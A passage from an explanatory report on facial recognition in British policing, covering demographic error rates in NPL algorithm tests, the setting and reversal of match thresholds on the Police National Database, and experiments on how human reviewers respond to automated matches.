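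His criteria allowed a system to pass if it showed no difference between groups, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it had no practical consequence. The second criterion makes a biased system more likely to pass if the test is small. For example, suppose software never wrongly flags white men but wrongly flags Black women on 0.3% of walks. In a test with 600 walks per group, treated as independent, a tester would expect about two false alerts on Black women. With none on white men, at least six would be needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the software would pass about 99 times in 100.

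Something similar happened with missed matches. At 0.60, with slightly looser face-detection settings than those in the table, the software found Black women on 83% of walks and the other groups on 90%. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, was 0.051, just over the limit of 0.05, so the result was recorded as not significant. But the data are consistent with any gap from zero to about 14 percentage points.

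Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the summary on the police's own website, kept to statistical wording and reported that at some settings performance showed "no statistical significance" between groups. Senior officers made broader claims. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police said the research showed how to "ensure the performance across race and gender is equal", according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition*. Jeremy Vaughan, chief constable of South Wales Police, said it confirmed that his force's use of the technology did not discriminate by gender, age or race. Big Brother Watch said the same results confirmed significant race and sex biases. The results gave the group some support on race at low thresholds, but men and women had similar numbers of false alerts.

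A better rule is for the tester to calculate the range of differences between groups that is consistent with the data, and to pass the system only if the whole range falls within a limit set beforehand. If the test is too small, the range will be too wide to pass, and the owner will have to collect more data.

### A perfect score on easy photographs

NPL used the same volunteers to test an Idemia algorithm that the British government intends to use in a new national service, mainly to search photographs after a crime. The Home Office published the results in *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025), along with NPL's test of the Cognitec algorithm that police currently use to search the Police National Database.

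The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test in which the software searched about 180,000 photographs for 401 volunteers. It ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, it made no false matches and no missed matches, so no group had a higher error rate than another.

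Differences appeared when the testers moved the threshold out of that range. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers. It found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for people not in the database wrongly returned a match. This false match rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41.

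The test used easy photographs, with faces in focus and open, visible eyes about 200 pixels apart, whereas an investigator may have a blurred still from a shop camera. A poor photograph lowers the score of a true match, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The results at a threshold of 7,727 therefore suggest, but do not prove, that Black women would be among the first people the software missed as pictures got worse. NPL warned that system owners might have to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. The Home Office has said that the findings will inform the service's settings, but to choose those settings it also needs results on the kind of stills investigators submit.

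### Two tests of the Essex software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) also replayed the 2022 street video through Corsight's software, which Essex Police use. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software found 89% of listed people at Essex's threshold of 55. The table gives the share of walks on which it wrongly flagged volunteers when checking them against a list of 180,000.

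| Threshold | People wrongly flagged | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.75% | 0.67% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.00% | 0.44% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 3 | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At match thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were statistically significant. At 55 they were not, and NPL called the software equitable at that setting. But there is no reason to think the difference vanishes between 50 and 55. The only clear change is that errors become too rare for a test of 401 people to reveal a pattern. One woman accounts for the whole 0.83% error rate, because the software matched her to somebody else on about half of her ten walks.

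NPL compared its estimate for the worst-served group with guidance from the College of Policing, which suggests that live systems should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the estimate for Black women was 1 in 375, so the software failed. The same calculation at a threshold of 55 gives 1 in 1,200, which narrowly passes, but it would have failed if a second woman among the 60 Black women tested had been wrongly matched. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 faces, for which the estimate at 55 is about 1 in 11,000. False alerts there should be rare for every group, even if Black women get more than others.

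In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the system during a live deployment in Chelmsford, Essex, where 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white people at about 10 in every 100. At a threshold of 55, the system found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in NPL's test.

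Both teams found a difference in the same direction. In NPL's data, the software found 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of white ones, with the widest gap between Black men (94.3%) and white men (86.5%). Cambridge reported a significant difference and NPL did not, but NPL's figures are consistent with a gap between Black and white volunteers of up to about 7 points, so the studies disagree less than this suggests.

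Test conditions probably explain much of the remaining difference. NPL used footage from bright summer days in London and Cardiff, while the Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own cameras in winter. When software finds nine people in ten, there is little room for it to find one group much more often than another, and harder conditions can widen the gap. More of NPL's Black volunteers came on 28 July, when the software found 93% of people, than on the other days, and on the worst day it found 84%, so some of the small gap in NPL's data may come from the day and not the algorithm. The Cambridge study is the better guide to how the system performed on Essex's streets, and NPL's is better for comparing products, because every product is tested on the same video.

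A higher rate of correct identification for Black people means that a wanted white man has a better chance of walking past unnoticed than a wanted Black man. Matt Bland, a Cambridge researcher, told Wilding and Booth that this warranted further investigation. Wrong alerts affect people who aren't on the watchlist, and here the Cambridge results also show the same pattern as NPL's results at low thresholds. Four of the six misidentified people were Black, although Black people were a quarter of the sample. Chance alone would produce four or more out of six about 4% of the time.

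Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is hard to reconcile with either study's results, although false alerts were rare in both.

A general tendency to score Black faces higher would explain both kinds of difference, since it would make a single threshold more lenient for them. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because in NPL's test Black men had the highest rate of correct identification but Black women had the highest rate of false alerts. NEC's software, tested on the same footage, found Black women least often. The direction of a difference can therefore change from one product to the next, so a buyer can't infer it from another product's test.

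### Testing again after every change

Essex Police deployed the system on 26 August 2025, then paused its use for several months. The force has given two explanations. Jennings links the pause to both the Cambridge study and three false alerts between 18 and 26 August, while Essex Police mention only the study. One false alert came from a watchlist image of just 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. Another, on a side-on photograph of a missing child, scored 75.46, well above the threshold.

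During the pause, the force and its supplier changed the system to ignore live faces less than 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and to reject watchlist faces under 100 pixels. According to Jennings, Corsight also altered the algorithm to reduce the difference in correct identifications. Such changes can affect both error rates. When Mansfield loosened NEC's face-detection settings slightly at threshold 0.60, correct identifications rose from 85% to 89% and false alerts from 0.25% to 0.30%. Jennings dates the Cambridge and NPL tests to before August 2025, so neither measured the new pixel limits.

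Essex's data ethics committee advised Essex Police to ask both research teams why their results differed and to plan regular tests of the algorithm, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight has since reported no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

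By the rule of three over n, that puts the overall rate below about 1 in 118,000, which is good. As in Western Australia, the count gives no rate for any group. It also doesn't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Even the overall count needs care, because Jennings records four false positives among 2,586,230 faces, where NPL's estimate for a watchlist of 1,800 would predict about 45. Passers-by may be harder to photograph than briefed volunteers, which would produce fewer alerts of every kind, or the force may count an alert as false only if it led officers to approach somebody.

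Retesting with NPL's video costs much less than the first test. The volunteers agreed to further use of their images, so testers can run a new version on the same footage without sending anyone back to Oxford Street. A rerun can show whether an update has made any group's rates worse, but an owner with different cameras still needs some volunteers to walk past them.

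## Choosing the match threshold, and the pressure to lower it

The owner of a face recognition system can change its error rates by moving the match threshold, without changing the software. British police chiefs did this twice within weeks in the autumn of 2024. They raised the threshold to reduce the difference in error rates between demographic groups, then lowered it again because investigators were losing leads.

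### What a higher threshold does

The chiefs were adjusting the face search on the Police National Database (PND), which British forces use to share records, including about 19 million custody photographs. The search uses software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on the same volunteers and clear photographs as the Idemia test. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in a gallery of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. Every column of the table after the second gives the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still returned someone.

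| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | Asian people | Black people | White people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

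At a threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return a false candidate about 4 times for white people, 400 times for Asian people and 550 times for Black people. The figure is 990 for Black women but only about 40 for Black men, so most of the errors in the combined rate for Black people involve women. The rate also varied by age and was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

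Newspapers reported that the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. The rate was clearly higher for Black women, but the ratio is uncertain because the 0.1% rate for white women, in roughly 800 searches, amounts to a single false match, and one more would have halved the ratio.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduces correct matches by 1.6 percentage points and cuts the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, which is a good trade on photographs this clear. Raising it to 0.90 removes the remaining false positives, but a different disparity then appears in the missed matches. At that setting, the software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. It missed Black men in 17% of searches and Asian men in 1%.

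Whether a higher threshold makes a system fairer also depends on whether one compares groups by the difference between their false positive rates or by the ratio. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the rates for Black and white people shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5, while the ratio grows from about 4 to more than 100. The National Physical Laboratory noticed the same pattern in the candidate lists, where a higher threshold made the groups' shares more unequal but reduced false positives for every group. For anyone worried about innocent people becoming suspects, the number of false candidates matters more than the ratio, so the higher threshold is better.

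### Who pays for each kind of error

In a search after a crime, a false match harms someone in the gallery, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person sought, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. NPL recalculated its results as if the people in the probe images had the same demographic mix as people arrested by police in 2020 to 2022. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, although they were about 1% of those arrested. Asian men made up 27% of the wrong faces and 7% of those arrested, while white men made up 29% of the wrong faces and 69% of those arrested.

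NPL's gallery held equal numbers from each group, but the PND does not. The PND is also about a hundred times as large, so a search at the same threshold will return more false candidates. If its photographs follow the arrest figures and false matches occur only within a person's own group, it holds about six times as many Black women as NPL's gallery and over eighty times as many white women. By the formula for gallery size, false positive rates at 0.80 would then be near 50% for Black women and 8% for white women, though clustered errors would make the real rates lower. These estimates are rough and rest on that single false match for a white woman. If they are roughly right, false positive rates are higher on the PND than in the test, and the ratio between the groups' rates is smaller.

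People inside a police force notice missed matches far more than false ones. An investigator whose search returns nobody notices at once and can complain to a senior officer. The investigator can't tell whether the threshold hid the right person or the database never included them, so every empty list looks like a lost lead. A missed match can also leave a victim without justice, which the investigator has good reason to point out. An operator who checks a list of wrong faces loses some time, but the innocent people on it are outside the force and usually never hear of the search. An equality officer or a lawyer might speak for them if given the error rates. So the complaints that reach a chief constable mostly favour a lower threshold, even if false matches do more harm.

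### How the Police National Database threshold went up and came down

*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) dates the start of face search on the Police National Database to the spring of 2014, though the Home Office gives the year as 2013. Alastair MacGregor, then the biometrics commissioner, had asked the police to keep him informed of their plans. He learned at a meeting of police chiefs that they had already uploaded 12 million custody photographs and that the search had gone live five days earlier. Forces ran 3,360 searches in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021, when the Home Office upgraded the algorithm, and 85,000 in 2022.

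Home Office tests in 2022 found that the upgrade increased correct matches sevenfold, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The same tests found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, so officials had a warning two years before police chiefs acted on one. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in winter 2023, alongside work to increase searching significantly.

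In September 2024 police chiefs learned from NPL's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

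Wilding and Boffey report that the NPCC went back to the old threshold the following month. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later dated both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Either way, the safer setting lasted only weeks. Amanda Blakeman, the NPCC's lead chief constable on the subject, defended the return to the old threshold as the way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm", according to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*.

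The public learned of the differential on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published NPL's report. The department's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test acknowledges that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell reporters which threshold the police were using. However, the summary puts the share of true matches returned at the police setting at over 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, since the software reached that share only in that range in NPL's results. At those thresholds, it also returned a wrong face in about one in ten searches or more for Black women who were not in the gallery.

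### How many of the lost matches were correct

The forces base their case on the fall from 56% to 14%, but a higher threshold is meant to return fewer faces, and both percentages include correct and incorrect matches. The police have not published how many of the lost matches were correct.

The number of correct matches lost to the higher threshold depends on the quality of the photographs, so the two percentages alone can't establish it. Suppose 56 of 100 searches returned candidates before the change and 14 did afterwards. If investigators' pictures were as clear as NPL's, even a threshold of 0.90 would have kept nine in ten of the correct matches. If all 14 remaining lists also held the right person, then about 15 of the 100 people sought were in the database, and the new setting lost one of them. The other 41 lost lists held only wrong faces. But if the pictures were so bad that the higher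 threshold hid three-quarters of the correct matches, nearly all 42 lost lists could have held the right person.

That second possibility is true only if the old setting returned hardly any lists containing only strangers when searching a gallery of 19 million. NPL's false positive rates make this hard to believe.

The forces may have been right that they lost something valuable. They now run more than 300,000 searches a year, so losing one correct match in every hundred searches, as in the example with clear photographs, would mean about 3,000 fewer identifications a year, some of them perhaps in serious cases. But they had not measured the loss, and two years later many still could not have done so. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that forces often lacked the management information to judge how effectively they used the searches, and that they "couldn't clearly show performance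 improvements".

A force could measure the effect of the threshold fairly cheaply by rerunning images from solved cases at both thresholds. It would use cases in which other evidence, such as DNA or a confession, had established who was in the image, and count how often the right person dropped off the list at the higher threshold. To measure false matches, it could run images of people known not to be in the gallery. Both tests would use the kind of picture investigators submit, which NPL's test did not. The sample would lean towards cases that were easier to solve, and so perhaps towards better pictures.

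Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked Wilding and Boffey whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. NPL's results suggest otherwise when the photographs are good, since at a threshold of 0.85 the software found 97.4% of people with almost no false positives. His question does apply when the photographs are poor, because both thresholds perform badly and each harms different people.

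A force doesn't need one threshold for every crime. South Wales Police use 0.64 for their live cameras and allow a lower setting only "with a full rationale" in the application, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The PND could work similarly, with a strict default and a written request to go lower in a murder or a kidnapping. Whoever made the request would have to justify the extra false candidates, and an auditor could count the requests. No legal standard requires any force to do this.

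### Officers check every result

The Home Office's main answer is that people review the algorithm's candidates before a false one can cause harm. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator accepts, and both must look for corroboration. According to the Home Office, no decision depends on the algorithm alone, and the police reissued their training and guidance after the test. NPL excluded the effect of such checks from its test. Separate experiments examine how often reviewers catch the algorithm's errors, but even a good check would not remove the difference between groups.

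Suppose officers wrongly accept one in ten false matches, whatever the person's group. At a threshold of 0.80 in NPL's test, 10,000 searches per group for people not in the database would lead to about 55 wrong identifications for Black people, 40 for Asian people and fewer than one for white people. The officers' check cuts the risk tenfold for every group. To remove the differential, officers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, and nobody has shown that they are.

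The training is also weaker than the reply implies. In a 2026 Home Office survey of 779 PND users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. The respondents were 13% of eligible users, so the true share may differ. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but 22 sent an incomplete audit return or none at all, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

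The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, first heard about the differential in late November 2025, some fourteen months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". By August 2026 the ICO was only monitoring the issue, though it reserved the right to act if the evidence of harm warranted it. Its *Facial recognition in policing* lists staff training, oversight reporting and equality impact assessments as the measures in place.

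Police and crime commissioners, who oversee the forces, were harsher. In a statement from their association, the APCC (2025), four of its leads concluded that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. They accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but thought this was "more by luck than design", and they objected that people who knew of the failures had not told the communities affected. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches by November 2025, but this is weak reassurance because people rarely learn that a face search made them suspects. A year later the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

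### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought the Idemia algorithm, which made no errors in NPL's test at a suitable threshold. In December 2025 the department planned operational tests for early 2026. By late 2026 it was promising to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Forces have therefore kept searching with the Cognitec software for more than two years after learning of the differential. In November 2026 Big Brother Watch objected that police were still searching at biased settings.

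Better software eases the trade-off because the scores for right and wrong people overlap less, but investigators will still submit blurred pictures that score below any sensible threshold, and some will still ask for a lower one. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which leaves the decision with the people who reversed it in 2024.

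The government also plans a law that would require police to show, through independent testing, that their software does not discriminate by age, sex or race. It plans a regulator that could pause deployments, too. The law would have to cover the threshold police use as well as the software, because even the Idemia algorithm treated age groups differently when NPL set the threshold too low.

### Amazon's default in 2018

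A threshold can also be too low because the owner never chose one. In 2018, Amazon's face comparison service, Rekognition, reported matches by default at a similarity score of 80%. That July, the American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use at least 95%, and soon afterwards recommended 99%.

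The advice was sensible, but customers had to know about it and change the default setting themselves. The percentage sign also made the score look like a probability. Amazon suspended police use of the service in June 2020. The service's 2018 numbers don't show how software on sale now performs, but buyers of any product should still ask which setting the vendor recommends for their use and what the error rates for each demographic group are at that setting.

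## How reviewers respond to an automated match

Some false matches will score above any threshold the owner chooses, and a human reviewer is usually expected to catch them. This works only if reviewers can tell strangers apart and still look carefully after seeing the system's answer. Psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly with pairs of photographs on a screen. Older studies had already cast doubt on human review, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 add more realistic systems and real algorithm errors.

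### Comparing strangers without help

People recognise friends easily, even on poor CCTV footage, but do much worse with strangers. In standard tests, where participants judge whether two faces shown side by side are the same person, the average person gets 20% to 30% of pairs wrong (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 2025).

Reviewing a candidate list is harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from the Cognitec software that the Australian passport office used to look for people applying under a false name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant.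 Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there. Thirty-six students, with no time limit, answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. Guessing at random among the nine possible answers would have scored about 11%, so the students had some skill, but answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%.

The researchers then gave passport staff a similar test, with 18 seconds per list. Twenty-four officers who checked such lists in their daily work got 48.1% right, and a comparison group of 48 students and members of the public got 47.6%. Seven facial examiners, specialists who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1% right but were still wrong on about three lists in ten.

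The task was difficult partly because the two photographs of the average adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart. That gap can't explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant. Those errors occurred because the software had selected strangers from a million people for their resemblance to the applicant. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, found a strong link between how similar two faces look and how accurately people judge them. A search of a large gallery therefore produces the comparisons that people find hardest.

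White and colleagues also noticed that participants did slightly better with applicants who were not white (52% right) than with white ones (48%). Earlier studies had usually found that people do worse with faces of another ethnicity. The researchers suggested that the software had more white lookalikes to choose from because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If so, reviewers will struggle most with strangers from whichever group has the most photographs in the gallery. The comparison was an afterthought and the difference was small, but it is a reason for police to check how well their reviewers do on each group in their own gallery.

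Police lists can also be much longer than eight faces. Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, describes a 2018 experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms, slower answers and less confidence among both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Two different weaknesses can produce the same overall accuracy. A reviewer may be unable to see the difference between two faces, or may be too ready to say "same". Researchers separate these with two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion, written c, is how much resemblance the reviewer demands before saying "same". Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 pairs of the same person and 100 pairs of strangers:

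| | Same-person pairs accepted | Pairs of strangers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 90 | 34 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Carol | 90 | 10 | 2.6 | 0 |

The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where H is the proportion of same-person pairs that the reviewer accepts, F is the proportion of strangers that the reviewer accepts, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For Anna, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. A positive c means a strict reviewer and a negative c a lenient one.

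Ben and Anna are equally good at telling faces apart, but Ben accepts a match on less resemblance. He finds ten more genuine matches than Anna, but he also puts 34 innocent people under suspicion through false matches, compared with her 20. Their overall accuracy is almost the same (78% for him, 80% for her). Carol is better than both at telling faces apart. Training or better photographs might bring Anna up to Carol's level, but anything that makes Anna expect a match is likely to make her accept less resemblance, as Ben does.

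### What a label does to the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output override or replace one's own judgement. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested for it in a task modelled on the work of staff who supervise airport passport gates. They ran three experiments with 30 students in each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. A coloured label beside each pair gave the right answer for 60% of pairs, the wrong answer for 20%, and read "unresolved" for the rest.

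In one experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. The students still did worse when the label was wrong, correctly rejecting 61% of pairs of different people labelled "same" and 69% of those labelled "different". In another, the researchers told students to check each label carefully, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The students then rejected 70% of pairs of different people when the label was right, 69% when it was "unresolved" and only 48% when it was wrong. Compared with "unresolved", the wrong label lowered their accuracy on these pairs by about 20 points, and the right label hardly raised it.

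The last experiment first built up students' trust in the labels. They saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for half of those pairs they learned after each answer whether they had been right. When wrong labels appeared in the final 70 pairs, accuracy on pairs of strangers was 39 points lower under a wrong label than under a right one. That estimate is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of strangers, so it rests on 30 answers. The other two experiments found a difference in the same direction.

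Fysh and Bindemann thought that labels might be drawing attention away from the faces, which would lower sensitivity. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs. Some saw labels that they believed came from a computer, some saw labels that they believed came from a person, and a control group saw none. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

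Volunteers accepted 25% of the strangers labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different", against 19% in the control group. Sensitivity was 1.24 under "same" labels and 1.38 under "different" ones, a gap within the margin of error. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05, meaning that volunteers told faces apart about as well as before but needed less resemblance to say "same". Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%, so an employer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this change.

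The label had the same effect whether the volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, even though more of them distrusted other people's judgement of faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). The effect therefore extends beyond automated matches. A shop manager who says "that's him" may influence a guard as much as an alert does, and a first reviewer's decision may influence a second reviewer who knows it.

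In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs in which one face had a digital mask. In a follow-up with 497 people, they told some reviewers that the algorithm was right 95% of the time and others 65%, but its labels were right half the time. The table shows how often reviewers accepted two different people as the same person.

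| Experiment | Label read "different" | Label read "same" | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 17% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Masks | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, reviewers told "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |
| Masks, reviewers told "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |

Masks led reviewers to make more mistakes and doubled the influence of the label. Reviewers were just as confident with masks as without them, so a supervisor can't rely on a reviewer's doubts to identify the difficult cases. A hood, a turned head or a blurred image might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only masks.

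Barragan and colleagues concluded that employers should make reviewers aware of algorithm errors, since stating an accuracy rate roughly halved the shift in criterion. The benefit to an innocent person was much smaller. An alert always labels a pair "same", and under that label reviewers who knew a rate accepted 29% or 32% of strangers, compared with 33% for those who did not. Most of the reduction in the criterion shift came from pairs labelled "different", where reviewers who knew a rate accepted more strangers than those who did not.

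Telling people how accurate a system is can also do harm. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 people, mostly students, the answers of a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. They described it as 95% accurate for some pairs, 70% accurate for others, and of unknown accuracy for the rest. When the algorithm was wrong, people's odds of answering correctly were about one and a half times as high under either of the other descriptions as when they were told it was 95% accurate. The 95% figure was close to the truth, so even an honest description of a good system may make its remaining errors harder to catch. People seem to assume that a system is accurate unless something makes them doubt it, which would explain why "95% accurate" reassured them here but worked as a warning in the other experiment.

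### Overruling the system when it is right

Reviewers also reject correct answers. Carragher and Hancock gave people labels based on a real algorithm's scores instead of invented labels. People did better with this help than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone, because most of them missed its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. Hua and colleagues cite another experiment in which people overruled a system that never made a mistake.

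Their own experiment shows how the two failures add up. They recruited 129 Americans online and showed each of them 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed two different people. A real algorithm had judged all 78 pairs correctly. The researchers reversed its answers for the six pairs on which it had come closest to an error, then told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time, which was its accuracy after the change. For each pair, participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the system's answer and then gave a final answer.

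Help from the system raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, which left the average person with 16 or 17 wrong answers. The system made only six errors, so in at least ten of those cases the person must have disagreed with the system when it was right. Anyone who copied all of the system's answers would have scored 92.3%.

Copying would also have made the person useless as a safeguard, since a reviewer improves on the system only by disagreeing when it is wrong. People were poor at this too, and gave way almost as readily to a wrong answer as to a right one. After seeing the system's answer, they corrected 1,513 of their own mistakes, about half of those they had made on pairs the system got right. On the pairs the system got wrong, their number of right answers fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

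People were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they had been less sure of their own. Those who called their answer a guess changed it to match the system on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong. For people who had felt "definitely" sure, both figures were 6.7%. Confidence is a useful but weak guide to accuracy, since 74% of the "definitely" answers were right, compared with 57% of the guesses.

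The design probably exaggerates the problem. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look again, whereas a real reviewer with a candidate on screen normally can. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were too small to be statistically significant. In the other experiments described here, the faces stayed in view alongside the label, and people still followed wrong labels.

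Letting people choose when to see the algorithm's answer doesn't solve the problem either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people the answer automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the rest. People asked for it on 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they asked, they tended to follow the answer, even when it was wrong.

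### Hurry and rare mistakes

Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they were in a hurry. They showed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. People changed their answers more often after two seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after ten (14.8%), and the system's help raised their accuracy most after two seconds. When the system was wrong, the number of right answers fell by 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The smaller fall after ten seconds fits the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only two errors per person at each speed, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Passport officers may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller, and a police officer who gets an alert as somebody walks past may have less.

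Most operational tasks contain fewer errors than these experiments. In Western Australia's trial of live cameras, an officer who agreed with every alert would have been right 97% of the time, but would have had no practice at rejecting one. In laboratory studies, people checking identity cards missed more impostors when impostors were rare. Ng describes a 2021 study by Weatherford and colleagues in which reviewers with at least a year of experience screening identity cards were as likely as other people to miss rare mismatches.

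By contrast, nearly every face on a candidate list from a search without a threshold is wrong. White and colleagues included the applicant in half of their lists, but by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Reviewers who almost never see a true match might become stricter and miss the few that appear. An investigator with a crime to solve has other reasons to expect a match, and White and colleagues did not test anyone in that position.

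### Real false matches

Barragan and colleagues acknowledged another weakness in the older experiments. Modern commercial algorithms would have classified all of the experiments' face pairs correctly. The errors a good algorithm does make involve strangers who look much more alike.

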